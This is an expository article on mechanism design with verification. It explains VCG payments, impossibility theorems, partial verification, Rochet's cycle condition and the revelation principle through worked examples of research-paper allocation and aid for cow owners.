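# Mechanisms with Verification: Truthful Allocation When Goods Can Be Hidden but Not Invented

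## Truthful allocation when reports cannot be checked

A mechanism with verification is a rule for distributing goods among several parties based on what they report about themselves, when part of those reports can be checked. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economic theory about writing rules for people who have private information and pursue their own interests. An organiser may want the goods to go where they are worth most, but only the parties know which goods they have and what those goods are worth, and they have a reason to lie whenever they would gain from it. Economists first worked out the theory for the case in which nobody can check anything. Those results, several of them impossibility theorems, are the baseline for judging what verification adds.

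### Definitions

The parties are called agents. An agent's *type* is its private information, here the goods it has and what each is worth. Each agent declares a type, which may differ from its true one. An *allocation* π assigns each good to at most one agent, and there may be a limit on how many goods one agent can take. An agent values a bundle at the sum of the values of the goods in it. A *payment* is the money an agent receives, and it is negative when the agent pays. A mechanism turns the declared types into an allocation and a payment for each agent.

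If wᵢ(π) is agent i's true value for the allocation and pᵢ its payment, then its utility is

uᵢ = wᵢ(π) + pᵢ

Economists call this form *quasi-linear*. As Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, it assumes that money measures how much an agent prefers one outcome to another and that agents can transfer money among themselves. It does not cover agents who value an extra unit of money more when they are poor.

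A report is a *dominant strategy* if it gives an agent at least as much utility as any other report, whatever the other agents declare. A mechanism is *truthful* if declaring the true type is a dominant strategy for every agent. This amounts to a long list of inequalities, one for each true type, each false report that an agent of that type could make and each set of reports from the others:

wᵢ(π) + pᵢ ≥ wᵢ(π′) + pᵢ′

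The true report yields π and pᵢ, and the false report yields π′ and pᵢ′. An *incentive constraint* is the condition that a given type does not gain by a given false report.

Greco and Scarcello (2014), in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, list further properties that a good mechanism should have when agents are truthful, and these recur throughout the subject:

- *Efficiency*: the allocation has the highest total value, by the true types, of all the allocations that are possible.
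- *Budget balance*: the payments sum to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group.
- *Individual rationality*: no truthful agent ends up worse off than by staying out, which here means that its utility is never negative.

### Eight papers and two researchers

Greco and Scarcello (2012), in an earlier version of the same article, illustrate the problem with the Italian research assessment for 2004–2010. Authors first scored their own publications. Each university then chose at most three publications per author to maximize the total of these self-assessed scores, without counting any publication for more than one author. A national agency evaluated the chosen publications, and research funding was to be proportional to the agency's scores.

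For example, a university might have two researchers and eight papers. The first wrote papers 1 to 5 and the second wrote papers 4 to 8, so they wrote papers 4 and 5 together.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Written by | first | first | first | both | both | second | second | second |

The best possible total is 51, from the two tens, the three eights and one of the sevens, and more than one allocation reaches it. The university can assign papers 1, 2 and 4 (worth 25) to the first researcher and papers 5, 7 and 8 (worth 26) to the second. It can also assign paper 1 and both joint papers (worth 26) to the first researcher and papers 6, 7 and 8 (worth 25) to the second. The researchers have reason to prefer one of these allocations to the other, although the university does not.

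Suppose each researcher keeps the value of the papers assigned to them, and the university would choose the first of these allocations if the reports were truthful. The first researcher can gain by hiding papers 2 and 3. In Greco and Scarcello's version, the researcher rates them at 2 instead of 7, with the same effect. The university now needs paper 6 to reach 51. Paper 6 can only go to the second researcher, so both joint papers go to the first, who gets 26 instead of 25. The total is unchanged, and the second researcher bears the whole loss.

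If paper 7 is worth 6 instead of 8, hiding papers can also hurt the university. The best total is now 50 (Greco and Scarcello print 51, which is the total for the original numbers), and a truthful first researcher gets 24 or 25, depending on which optimal allocation the university picks. If the first researcher hides papers 2 and 3, the university assigns papers 1, 4 and 5 to the first researcher and papers 6, 7 and 8 to the second. The first researcher then gets 26, the second gets 23, and the total drops to 49.

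Greco and Scarcello show that trying to settle the dispute over joint papers by splitting every submitted paper's value equally among its authors, no matter whose quota it fills, encourages a different lie. With the original numbers, the truthful first researcher gets 25 from the first allocation: 17 for papers 1 and 2, plus half of the joint papers' value of 16. If the researcher instead rates papers 2 and 3 at 9 each, the university assigns the researcher papers 1, 2 and 3, which are really worth 24, and fills the second researcher's quota with at least one joint paper. This raises the first researcher's share to at least 28 but lowers the university's total to 50.

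### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Payments can remove the gain from lying. Nisan illustrates this with the sale of a single item. If the item goes free to whoever reports the highest value, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, everybody bids below their true value. William Vickrey's solution was to charge the winner the second-highest bid. A bidder's report then affects whether it wins but not the price it would pay, so a truthful bidder wins exactly when the item is worth more to it than that price.

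The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this to allocations of any kind. It takes its name from Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The mechanism selects the allocation π with the highest total declared value and gives agent i the payment

pᵢ = (the value of π to all the other agents, as they declared it) − hᵢ

where hᵢ can be any amount that does not depend on i's own report. The proof that truth is dominant takes only a few lines. Add agent i's own value for π to this payment, and its utility is the total value of π to everybody, minus a constant that i cannot influence. Agent i therefore wants the allocation with the highest total, counting its own true values and the others' declared ones. The mechanism picks exactly that allocation if i tells the truth, so no lie can lead to a better one.

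Clarke's version sets hᵢ equal to the highest total value the other agents could have reached without i. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value, and its utility is the highest total value with it minus the highest total value without it. Nisan proves that under this rule no agent receives money from the mechanism and that, if no agent values any outcome negatively, no agent ends up with negative utility.

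In the eight-paper example, either researcher alone would take one ten and two eights, worth 26. Suppose the university chooses the allocation that gives the first researcher 25 and the second 26. The second would also get 26 without the first, so the first pays nothing and keeps 25. The first would get 26 instead of 25 without the second, so the second pays 1 and also ends with 25. If the university chooses the other allocation, the researchers swap roles and both still end with 25.

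Hiding papers 2 and 3 no longer helps. The first researcher gets papers worth 26 but pays 1, because the second researcher is down to 25, and so the first is back at 25. In the variant with paper 7 worth 6, lying leaves the first researcher worse off. A truthful first researcher ends with 50 − 26 = 24. One who lies gets papers worth 26 but pays 3, because the second researcher falls from 26 to 23, and ends with 23. The lie reduces the first researcher's outcome and the university's total by the same amount, 1.

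VCG is thus truthful, efficient and individually rational here. But the researchers' utilities add up to 50, while the papers are worth 51, because the university keeps one unit as a payment. In the variant the difference is 2.

### Impossibility theorems

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), its background paper for that year's economics prize, warns that sharing out the surplus payments destroys the incentive to be truthful, while wasting them is inefficient. The variant shows how sharing them rewards a false report. Suppose the university splits the 2 units it collects equally, so that two truthful researchers end with 25 each. Now suppose the first researcher rates papers 2 and 3 at 6.5 instead of 7. The university assigns that researcher paper 1, one of those two papers and one joint paper, which are really worth 25 in total, and charges 1. The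 second researcher's payment depends on the first's declared values. By those values, the first researcher could have had 26 alone and now has 24.5, so the second must pay 1.5. The university now collects 2.5 and returns 1.25 to each, so the first researcher ends with 25.25 instead of 25 because the second paid more.

A cleverer refund does not solve the problem either, and the reason has two parts. The first is that no mechanism outside the VCG family is both truthful and efficient. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green 1977) showed that the mechanisms Groves had proposed are the only ones that make truth-telling a dominant strategy and always reach the efficient decision. The proof allowed agents to have almost any preferences, which left open whether narrower assumptions would admit something better. *Groves'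 Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström 1979) closed most of that gap by proving the same uniqueness for any convex set of possible valuations, meaning one that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Valuations that add up the values of single goods form such a set, so the result covers cases like the eight papers.

Second, VCG payments cannot in general be made to balance. The example proves this for two agents. If W is the best total value, the two VCG payments add up to W − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ depends only on the second agent's report and h₂ only on the first's. For the payments to cancel, W must always equal h₁ + h₂, so a change in the first researcher's report must change W by the same amount whatever the second researcher declares. But if the first researcher leaves out papers 2 and 3, W stays at 51 when the second declares paper 7 to be worth 8, and falls from 50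 to 49 when the second declares it to be worth 6. No choice of h₁ and h₂ therefore balances the payments in all four cases.

Together, these two parts imply that no truthful mechanism is both efficient and budget-balanced when agents may have a wide enough range of valuations. Economists usually call this result the Green-Laffont impossibility. In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) credit the second part to a separate article that Green and Laffont published in French in 1977, and also to different proofs by Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker.

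Laffont and Maskin give a test for when balance is impossible in problems where agents jointly choose the quantity of a public good. With two agents, balance is impossible if each can always shift the chosen quantity slightly by changing its report. With three or more, there is an exception when each agent's value for a quantity K is the quadratic θK − K²/2, where θ is the agent's private information. In that case, a suitable choice of the hᵢ balances the payments. Laffont and Maskin found that balance failed for several other families of valuations, and conjectured that the quadratic case is the only non-trivial exception.

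Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, proved that in a broad class of problems, including some about private goods, truthful mechanisms fail to reach an optimum in virtually all cases. An outcome is optimal here if no agent can be made better off without making another worse off, so money that leaves the group counts as a loss. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result to economies in which people only exchange goods, for every truthful mechanism whose outcome varies continuously with the reports.

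One solution is to stop requiring that truthful reporting be a dominant strategy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found an efficient and balanced mechanism in which reporting truthfully maximizes each agent's expected payoff, given its beliefs about the others and provided that they are truthful too. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, some agents would rather stay out once they know their own type, so participation must be compulsory.

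Truthfulness is harder to achieve without money. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no nontrivial voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting, and Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same conclusion. In Nisan's formulation, if there are at least three possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, a truthful rule under which every outcome can win must be a dictatorship, which always selects one particular voter's favourite. Allocation problems leave slightly more room for truthful rules, because an agent who cares only about its own share does not rank outcomes in every possible order. The university could let the first researcher take its three best papers and the second choose from the rest, and neither would gain by lying. This reaches a total of 51 with the original numbers, but only 49 if paper 7 is worth 6,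 which is the same total as the lie produced.

### What a check could change

All these theorems assume that an agent can report any type it likes and that payments depend only on the reports. A check can relax either assumption. If it prevents or exposes some false reports, the mechanism needs incentive constraints only for the lies that an agent can still get away with. If the results arrive before the money is paid, payments can also depend on what the goods turned out to be worth. Greco and Scarcello use verified values this way to distribute all 51 units truthfully, with a payment rule based on the Shapley value, which gives each member of a group its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining.

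Whether a lie is caught depends on which goods are checked. The Italian agency evaluated only the papers that universities submitted. It would catch a researcher who rated papers 2 and 3 at 9 to get them submitted, because it would score them at 7. But if the researcher hid them, they would not be submitted, and the agency would never learn that they were worth 7. Greco and Scarcello point out that if researchers simply keep the value of their assigned papers, even the threat of severe punishment would not stop them from hiding papers, because nobody would discover the lie.

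## Which lies an agent can tell, and why ruling some out helps

The Italian agency could catch a researcher who overrated a submitted paper, but not one who hid a paper. The value of such a partial check depends on which false reports an agent of each type can make without being caught. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) introduced a set M(t) for each type t, containing the types that an agent of true type t can report. M(t) always contains t itself, and if nobody can check anything, it contains every type.

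### Permitted reports

Let S be the set of goods that an agent has, and v(g) the value of a good g. The simplest one-sided check leaves only hiding. Everybody knows what each good is worth, and no agent can claim a good it lacks:

M(S) = {S′ : S′ ⊆ S}

An agent with k goods then has 2ᵏ permitted reports, including the truth. In the eight-paper example, a researcher who wrote five of the papers could claim any of 256 sets of papers if nobody checked authorship. If the university checks it, the researcher can claim only the 32 sets that contain no one else's papers.

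If the check covers ownership but agents can still state any values they like, the permitted reports are

M(S, v) = {(S′, v′) : S′ ⊆ S, with any values v′}

A check can also cover the values themselves, but only in one direction. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, give the example of agents who cannot report a higher value than the true one but are free to report a lower one. If goods that an agent lacks count as having value zero, this "no overbidding" condition is

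M(v) = {v′ : v′(g) ≤ v(g) for every good g}

Verification rules out exaggerating and overclaiming but still permits hiding. In some auctions, such as those in *Combinatorial Auctions without Money* (2013), the check covers only the bundle a bidder wins, so the permitted reports also depend on the allocation.

If a mechanism maximizes total declared value, hiding a good has the same effect as declaring it worthless, because either way the good adds nothing to the total. A public register of papers would therefore do little to stop researchers from effectively hiding their papers if they could still rate them at zero. The two lies differ when the allocation depends on ownership itself. For example, an applicant for aid who declares a house worthless still admits to owning it.

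### Lies that are impossible and lies that come out later

Some lies fail because they require something the agent does not have. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) gives the example of a person with $10 in their pocket, who can say they have $20 but cannot produce it, while a person with $20 can do both. Strausz models this by assigning a utility of minus infinity to an agent that has to back up a claim it cannot support. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) similarly treats partial verification as a special case of costly lying, in which each report costs the agent either nothing or an infinite amount.

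Checks of this kind tend to be one-sided. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) point out in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* that if an organiser asks for a document and the agent does not provide it, the organiser cannot tell whether the agent has it. They cite an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a good pianist can play badly on purpose but a bad pianist cannot play well. Sher and Vohra (2015), in *Price discrimination through communication*, study a seller who offers discounts to groups such as students, and ask how a customer could prove that they are *not* a student. In their model, each type of buyer has a set of evidence and can pass for any type whose evidence is a subset of its own, which has the same form as hiding goods.

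Other lies succeed at first and are discovered later. The mechanisms that Greco and Scarcello study have two phases. In the first, agents declare their types and the mechanism allocates the goods, so a liar may get what it wanted. In the second, a verifier reveals the true values of the allocated goods, and the mechanism then computes payments.

In *Mechanism Design*, Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues analyse the case in which an agent caught lying keeps the outcome but loses its payment. They note that this penalty can be too weak, because an agent who likes the outcome enough will lie even if it is certain to lose the payment. A large enough fine would deter the lie. Losing the payment is enough if the mechanism is individually rational and every outcome is a burden to the agent, such as a job it has to carry out. A liar would then do the job unpaid, while a truthful agent at least breaks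 even. One can therefore leave a lie out of M(t) if it is impossible, or if the penalty for it is certain and outweighs anything the agent could gain.

### Deleting incentive constraints

Fix the reports of all the other agents. Let f(t) be the outcome when the agent reports type t, let t(x) be the value that an agent of true type t places on outcome x, and let p(t) be the payment for reporting t. Truth is then a best response if

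t(f(t)) + p(t) ≥ t(f(t′)) + p(t′) for every t′ in M(t)

An agent of type t cannot make a report outside M(t), so the mechanism needs no incentive constraint to deter one. Sher and Vohra represent the remaining constraints as an "incentive graph", which connects two types only if one can pass for the other. With eight papers of known value, a researcher could hold any of 256 sets, which gives 65,280 pairs of a true set and a false one. If researchers can only hide papers, 6,305 of those pairs remain.

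Any mechanism that was truthful without checks is still truthful with them, because constraints have only disappeared. Others may become truthful as well. (Checks can also give untruthful mechanisms a use, since the revelation principle, which normally makes it enough to study truthful ones, can fail.)

As an example, suppose an agency wants to give aid only to people with no goods. A person with no goods values the aid at 3, and an owner of one good values it at 5. The owner might value it more because the aid is animal feed and the good is a cow. Let p₀ be the payment to somebody who declares no goods and p₁ the payment to somebody who declares one. The agency needs two conditions:

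- An owner does not gain by hiding the good: p₁ ≥ 5 + p₀, so p₁ − p₀ must be at least 5.
- A person with no goods does not gain by claiming one: 3 + p₀ ≥ p₁, so p₁ − p₀ must be at most 3.

Any payment large enough to make owners give up the aid will also make people without goods prefer the money. This happens because the agency wants to give the aid to the person who values it less. Sher and Vohra recall that when a seller has one item and buyers have no evidence, payments can make an allocation truthful only if buyers with higher values are at least as likely to get the item.

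If anybody who claims to own a good has to show it, a person without goods can no longer claim one. The upper limit of 3 then disappears, and a difference of 5 works. The agency can give the aid and no money to people who declare no goods, and give 5 to each owner. Owners can still hide their goods, which was the lie that threatened the aid programme, but the payment keeps them honest. The check stops people without goods from collecting that payment.

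The agency could also check after the allocation. A person without goods who claimed to have one would then get no aid and lose the payment of 5, ending with 0 instead of 3, so withholding the payment is a sufficient penalty here.

Sher and Vohra found a similar reversal in sales. When buyers can present evidence, the mechanism that earns the seller the most may give a buyer who values the item more a lower chance of getting it than a buyer who values it less, even if the first buyer has all the evidence the second has.

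### The cycle condition

The contradiction in the aid example came from a pair of lies in which each type claimed to be the other. In 1987, Jean-Charles Rochet published a general condition for payments to exist when agents can report any type. His *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024) surveys the literature that followed. *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*, by Auletta, Penna and colleagues, states the version of the condition for partial verification.

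Define the gain from a lie, before payments, as

g(t, t′) = t(f(t′)) − t(f(t))

A cycle is a sequence of types that returns to its starting point, in which each type can report the next one. If there are finitely many types, payments that make the allocation rule f truthful exist exactly when no cycle has a positive total gain. A positive total means that the types in the cycle would be better off overall if each received the next one's outcome. In the aid example without checks, the owner gains 5 by hiding the good and the person without goods loses 3 by claiming one, so the total is 2 and no payments can make f truthful.

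It is easy to prove that the condition is necessary. Suppose that some payments make f truthful. For each step from a type t to the next type t′ in a cycle, the incentive constraint can be written as

p(t) − p(t′) ≥ g(t, t′)

Adding these inequalities around the cycle makes the left side zero, because each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total gain therefore cannot be positive.

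To prove that the condition is sufficient, one constructs the payments. Consider all chains of permitted lies that start from t, in which t reports t₁, an agent of type t₁ reports t₂, and so on. Let p(t) be the largest total gain of any such chain, counting the chain with no lies as zero. The maximum exists because going around a cycle never adds anything, so it is enough to compare the finitely many chains that visit no type twice. If t can report t′, then one way to build a chain from t is to step to t′ and continue along the best chain from there. Hence

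p(t) ≥ g(t, t′) + p(t′)

which is the incentive constraint for that lie. With several agents, the condition has to hold for each agent and for every combination of reports by the others. The payments can differ from one combination to the next.

A third type of applicant shows why the construction uses chains. Suppose some people own two goods and value the aid at only 2. Paying them 2 would stop them from hiding both goods to get the aid, but they could still hide one good and collect the 5 meant for owners of one, so the agency has to pay them 5 as well. The best chain from their type has a gain of 0 for hiding the first good and 5 for hiding the second. Each payment that stops one lie can make another attractive, and if some cycle had a positive total gain, the payments would have to rise forever.

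### Hiding and the direction of the check

If agents can only hide goods, every false report contains fewer goods than the true type, so a chain of lies can never form a cycle. With finitely many types, payments can therefore make every allocation rule truthful, even one that gives aid only to people who own an odd number of goods. The same holds if agents cannot overbid on any good, because each lie then lowers at least one value and raises none.

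In *Truthfulness Flooded Domains and the Power of Verification for Mechanism Design*, Fotakis and Zampetakis use Rochet's theorem to draw the same conclusion for one-sided checks in general. The theory without checks is much more restrictive and rules out even an allocation as simple as the agency's.

Cycles can occur if agents can misstate values as well as hide goods. However, the set of declared goods can only stay the same or shrink at each step. Since a cycle returns to its starting point, the set must stay the same throughout. The cycle condition therefore needs to hold only among types with the same goods.

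For example, suppose the agency cannot tell how much an applicant values the aid. Among people with the same goods, it cannot give the aid to those who value it at 1 and refuse it to those who value it at 3, because the total gain from exchanging their reports would be 2. But it can treat people with different goods however it likes. The original rule, which gives aid to everyone without goods and to no one with them, satisfies the condition because it treats people with the same goods alike.

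Private values make the rule more expensive. All owners of one good have to receive the same payment, because they would otherwise state whichever value brought the largest payment. If any of them might value the aid at 8, the agency has to pay each of them 8 more than it pays people without goods. If an owner's value for the aid had no upper limit, no payment would be high enough, even though no cycle would have a positive gain. The theorem therefore needs finitely many types or some further bound. Fotakis and Zampetakis state it for infinite sets of types without adding such a bound.

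A check that limits lies equally in both directions often doesn't help. Caragiannis and colleagues consider agents whose possible valuations form a convex set and who can only report a valuation close to the true one. Payments can make exactly the same allocation rules truthful as when agents can report anything, however small the permitted distance. Similarly, in voting without money, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem about dictatorships still holds even if voters can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their rankings.

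Catching only large lies can fail to help because small lies can add up to large ones. Fotakis and Zampetakis consider checks that leave a path of small permitted lies between any two types. They prove that if the preferences along the path stay between those at its ends, in a sense they make precise, then ruling out a gain from every small lie also rules out a gain from the large one. A truthful mechanism must already rule out gains from the small lies, so catching large lies makes no additional rules truthful. There are exceptions, such as when an organiser places two facilities along a line and people want one nearby. Catching large lies about location then makes some additional rules truthful.

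### The cost of the payments

Under Rochet's condition, suitable payments exist, but they may be large. Caragiannis and colleagues looked for the smallest payments that keep the mechanism individually rational. They proved that, if any such payments exist, one set is the lowest for every type at once. This is because, if two sets of payments both work, taking the lower of the two payments for each type also works.

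In the aid example with two types, the smallest payments are −3 for a person without goods and 2 for an owner. The agency therefore charges people without goods 3 for aid they value at 3, which leaves them no better off and defeats the purpose of the aid. If the agency doesn't charge them, it has to pay every owner 5. With nine owners for each person without goods, it would spend 45 on payments to deliver aid that the recipient values at 3. Even with the smallest payments, it would spend a net 15, in addition to the aid itself.

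The payments also don't have to sum to zero. The proof of the cycle condition deals with one agent at a time and doesn't link one agent's payment to another's. In the aid example, budget balance and individual rationality are incompatible. A person without goods can be charged at most 3, whatever the other applicants report, and an owner must receive 5 more than that person would, so every owner receives at least 2. If all the applicants are owners, the agency has nobody to collect this money from.

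Making participation compulsory would remove the conflict. With two applicants, the agency could pay 5 to each one who declares a good and charge that 5 to the other. These payments always balance, and neither applicant can influence their own charge. But a person without goods who applied alongside an owner would pay 5 for aid worth 3 to them.

The eight papers show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose their values are public, researchers can only hide papers, and the university wants to give the first researcher papers worth 25 and the second papers worth 26. The first researcher could get 26 by hiding papers 2 and 3, so the university has to pay that researcher 1. The second already has the best three papers available and needs no payment. The researchers end up with 52 between them, although the papers are worth 51. The university could reduce each researcher's payment by an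 amount that depends only on the other's report, but as in VCG, these amounts would have to balance the budget for every pair of reports.

### Truthfulness without payments

Some organisers cannot use money at all. In kidney exchange, for example, most countries forbid payment for organs. The test for truthfulness is then stricter: no type may prefer the outcome of any permitted report to its own. In symbols,

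t(f(t)) ≥ t(f(t′)) for every t′ in M(t)

With payments, a gain from one lie is acceptable if losses elsewhere in the cycle outweigh it, but without them a single profitable lie makes the mechanism fail.

The aid rule fails this test even if the agency checks every claim of ownership, because an owner gains 5 by hiding the good. It would pass if owners had no use for the aid. The opposite rule, which gives aid only to owners, needs no payments. People without the good would like to claim it but cannot, and owners have no reason to hide theirs.

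Ball and Kattwinkel describe the same asymmetry with a test that one type of agent can pass and another cannot. An organiser can reserve a desirable good for the type that can pass, but not for the type that cannot, because the first type would fail on purpose. They point out that the organiser could reserve the good for the type that cannot pass if agents were unable to fail deliberately and the organiser could see when they had skipped the test. Similarly, an aid agency could reserve aid for people who own little if it searched their homes, but not if it only asked them to show what they own.

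The amount of checking needed to avoid using payments depends on which lies are profitable. Ceppi and colleagues call a false report *harmless* if the agent would never gain by making it, and the organiser needs to check only for false reports that aren't harmless. In the aid example, the only profitable lie is an owner's claim to have no goods. The agency would need a way to detect hidden goods, which it can't do by asking to see them.

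Fotakis and Zampetakis prove that some one-sided check can make a rule truthful without money exactly when the profitable lies do not form a cycle. They argue that any reasonable rule meets this condition. If two types each preferred the other's outcome, for example, the organiser could swap the outcomes and make both better off. But the check a rule needs may be impossible to carry out.

If payments make a rule truthful without checks, they can be used to identify checks that could replace them. Fotakis and Zampetakis show that it is enough to rule out every lie that would leave the liar with less money than the truth would. Any other lie brings the agent at least as much money as the truth. Since the agent does not gain from such a lie even with the payments, it cannot gain from it once they are removed. In Vickrey's auction of a single item, the lies to rule out are overbids that would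 let a losing bidder win. If a check makes overbidding impossible, the seller can give the item to the highest bidder for free, and nobody has a reason to lie.

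## Whether it is enough to study truthful mechanisms

The conditions in the previous section determine which allocation rules a truthful mechanism can carry out. But an organiser usually cares more about who gets the goods than about whether the reports are true, so it could also use a mechanism in which some agents lie predictably and the goods still go to the right people. If nobody can check reports, a truthful mechanism can carry out any allocation rule that such a mechanism can, by a theorem called the *revelation principle*. The theorem can fail when some reports are impossible, and the only mechanism that carries out a given rule may then be one in which agents lie.

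### The revelation principle

Let g be a rule that assigns an outcome to every report, and let r(t) be the report that an agent of type t likes best among those it can make. The rule g *implements* an allocation rule f if the outcome the agent gets, g(r(t)), equals f(t) for every type t. The revelation principle is the claim that if any mechanism implements f, a truthful one does too.

The proof constructs a new mechanism in which the organiser asks each agent for its type t and then makes the report r(t), which may be a lie, on the agent's behalf. An honest agent therefore gets g(r(t)), as before. If an agent of type t claims to be t′, the organiser reports r(t′) and the agent gets g(r(t′)). But the agent could have reported r(t′) itself under the original rule, and it preferred r(t), so the false claim gains it nothing.

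This last step assumes that t can report r(t′), which is always true without checks. With checks, we know only that t can report t′ and that t′ can report r(t′). If t cannot report r(t′), the new mechanism lets t get an outcome it could not get before, and t may lie to get it.

The principle has another limitation, unrelated to checks. In general it guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, meaning that no agent gains by lying if the others are truthful, and there may be other equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example with two agents, each of whom wants to lie if the other does, so both lying is also an equilibrium, and it is worse for the organiser. The organiser can eliminate it by adding a third message that corresponds to no type, but a truthful mechanism has no such message. Whitmeyer proves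 that organisers can always restrict themselves to truthful mechanisms only if they assume that agents will play the equilibrium the organiser likes best. The problem is less pressing when truth is a dominant strategy, because an agent then doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

### An allocation that depends on a lie

Suppose the aid agency from the previous section has no money for payments. Applicants own two cows, one cow or none, and they all want the aid. The agency wants to give it to everyone except owners of two cows. It counts the cows on each farm, so nobody can claim a cow they lack, but each applicant can hide at most one cow with a neighbour.

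A truthful mechanism has to give the aid to people who report one cow. Owners of two cows will then hide one and get the aid as well. The agency can instead give the aid only to people who report no cows:

| Cows owned | Possible reports | Intended outcome | Report made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 1 | no aid | 2 or 1 | no aid |
| 1 | 1 or 0 | aid | 0 | aid |
| 0 | 0 | aid | 0 | aid |

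Owners of one cow hide it and get the aid, while owners of two cannot hide both. Everyone gets what the agency intended, but only because owners of one cow lie. Green and Laffont's original counterexample to the revelation principle, which Strausz reproduces, has the same structure.

### The nested range condition

Green and Laffont identified exactly which sets of permitted reports preserve the revelation principle. Their *nested range condition* is

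if t′ is in M(t) and t″ is in M(t′), then t″ is in M(t)

In other words, an agent that can pass for another type can also pass for every type that the other can pass for. This fills the gap in the proof. Since t can report t′ and t′ can report r(t′), t can also report r(t′).

Suppose the condition fails, so that type t can report t′ and t′ can report t″, but t cannot report t″. Then there is a rule that only an untruthful mechanism can implement. Suppose every agent wants the same prize, and the mechanism gives it only to those who report t″. Type t′ gets the prize by reporting t″, but type t cannot. A truthful mechanism with the same result would have to give the prize to anyone who reports t′, so t would report t′ and get it too.

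Unrestricted hiding satisfies the condition, because a subset of a subset of S is also a subset of S. The condition still holds if agents can also state any values for the goods they declare. The "no overbidding" check satisfies it too, since an agent that lowers its values twice could have lowered them by the same total amount in one step. In all these cases, an organiser loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms.

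*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) shows how to construct the truthful version when applicants can withhold information and all want to be accepted. The organiser accepts everybody who could have got in under the old rule by withholding something. The same people get in, without needing to withhold anything. This construction fails in the cow example because it accepts owners of one cow, so owners of two can get in by hiding one.

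In *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) study agents who can hide favourable evidence about their projects but cannot fabricate it. They rely on the nested range condition, which lets them consider only truthful mechanisms without loss of generality. They suggest that their results may explain why organisations use cutoffs to select projects.

The condition fails whenever agents can hide some goods but not too many, since two small acts of hiding can add up to one that is too large. It also fails if a check catches only large misstatements. Suppose values are whole numbers, agents can misstate their values by at most 1, and every agent wants a benefit. An organiser who wants to give it to agents with values of 9 or less can do so by giving it to everyone who reports 8 or less. Agents with a value of 9 will report 8, and those with a value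 of 10 cannot.

Many of the negative results in the previous section, in which catching large lies made no additional rules truthful, therefore apply only to truthful mechanisms. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that their results of this kind no longer hold if the organiser is willing to let agents lie.

### Evidence that agents can withhold but not forge

In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) describe a piece of evidence by the set of types that could show it. A house deed, for example, proves that an agent is one of the types that own a house. They assume that agents can present all their evidence at once, a property called *normality*. A version of the revelation principle then holds, so it is enough to study mechanisms in which each agent states its true type and presents all its evidence.

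As with hidden goods, the nested range condition holds: if t has all the evidence that t′ has, and t′ has all that t″ has, then t has all that t″ has.

Ben-Porath and colleagues use the principle to study problems such as how a dean should assign one job slot to a department. Every department wants the slot and may have evidence about how valuable the appointment would be. No money changes hands. The dean could commit to a rule in advance, or could look at the evidence and then choose the department that seems best. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that committing to the best rule gives the dean no more than choosing after seeing the evidence.

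Their argument concerns departments that present the same evidence, so the dean cannot tell them apart and treats them all as average. A department that is better than average would present evidence to set itself apart if it had any, and no rule can supply evidence it lacks. A worse-than-average department may be withholding evidence. The dean could promise to reward it for revealing that evidence, but the only available reward is a better chance at the slot, and the dean wants the evidence in order to give that department a worse chance.

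The optimal mechanism can also make honesty the best policy for each department, whatever the others do, without making the dean worse off. These results cover a broader class of problems, but they require that all types of an agent rank the possible outcomes in the same order or in reverse order.

Normality fails when agents cannot present all their evidence. Suppose a reviewer will read only one paper per researcher and wants to reward those who have written two good ones. Neither paper alone proves that a researcher has written both, because someone who had written only that one could also submit it. The reviewer can do better by asking researchers what they have written and then choosing at random which of the claimed papers to read. A researcher who claims two good papers but has only one risks being caught, and a large enough penalty will deter the lie.

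Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, show more generally that mechanisms in which each agent reports only once are no longer enough when agents cannot send every combination of the messages available to them.

### What payments change

If the agency can pay applicants, it can use a truthful mechanism for the cows. Suppose the aid is worth 3 to every applicant, and the agency pays 3 to each person who reports two cows. Owners of two cows then have no reason to hide one, and nobody else can claim to have two. But the untruthful mechanism achieves the same allocation without paying anyone. Caragiannis and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that an organiser may prefer an untruthful mechanism because it is cheaper, even when a truthful one exists.

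Payments do not always restore the revelation principle. In the previous section, when owners valued the aid more and nobody checked claims, a cycle of lies ruled out any truthful way of giving it only to people without cows. Now suppose a shelter admits only people without cows, and any of them can register at no cost. If the agency gives the aid only to registered residents, everyone without a cow will register and get it, and owners will not be able to. To achieve the same result, a truthful mechanism would still have to give the aid to people who say they have no cows and live outside the shelter. Owners could claim to be such people, and such people could claim to be owners, so the same cycle would rule it out.

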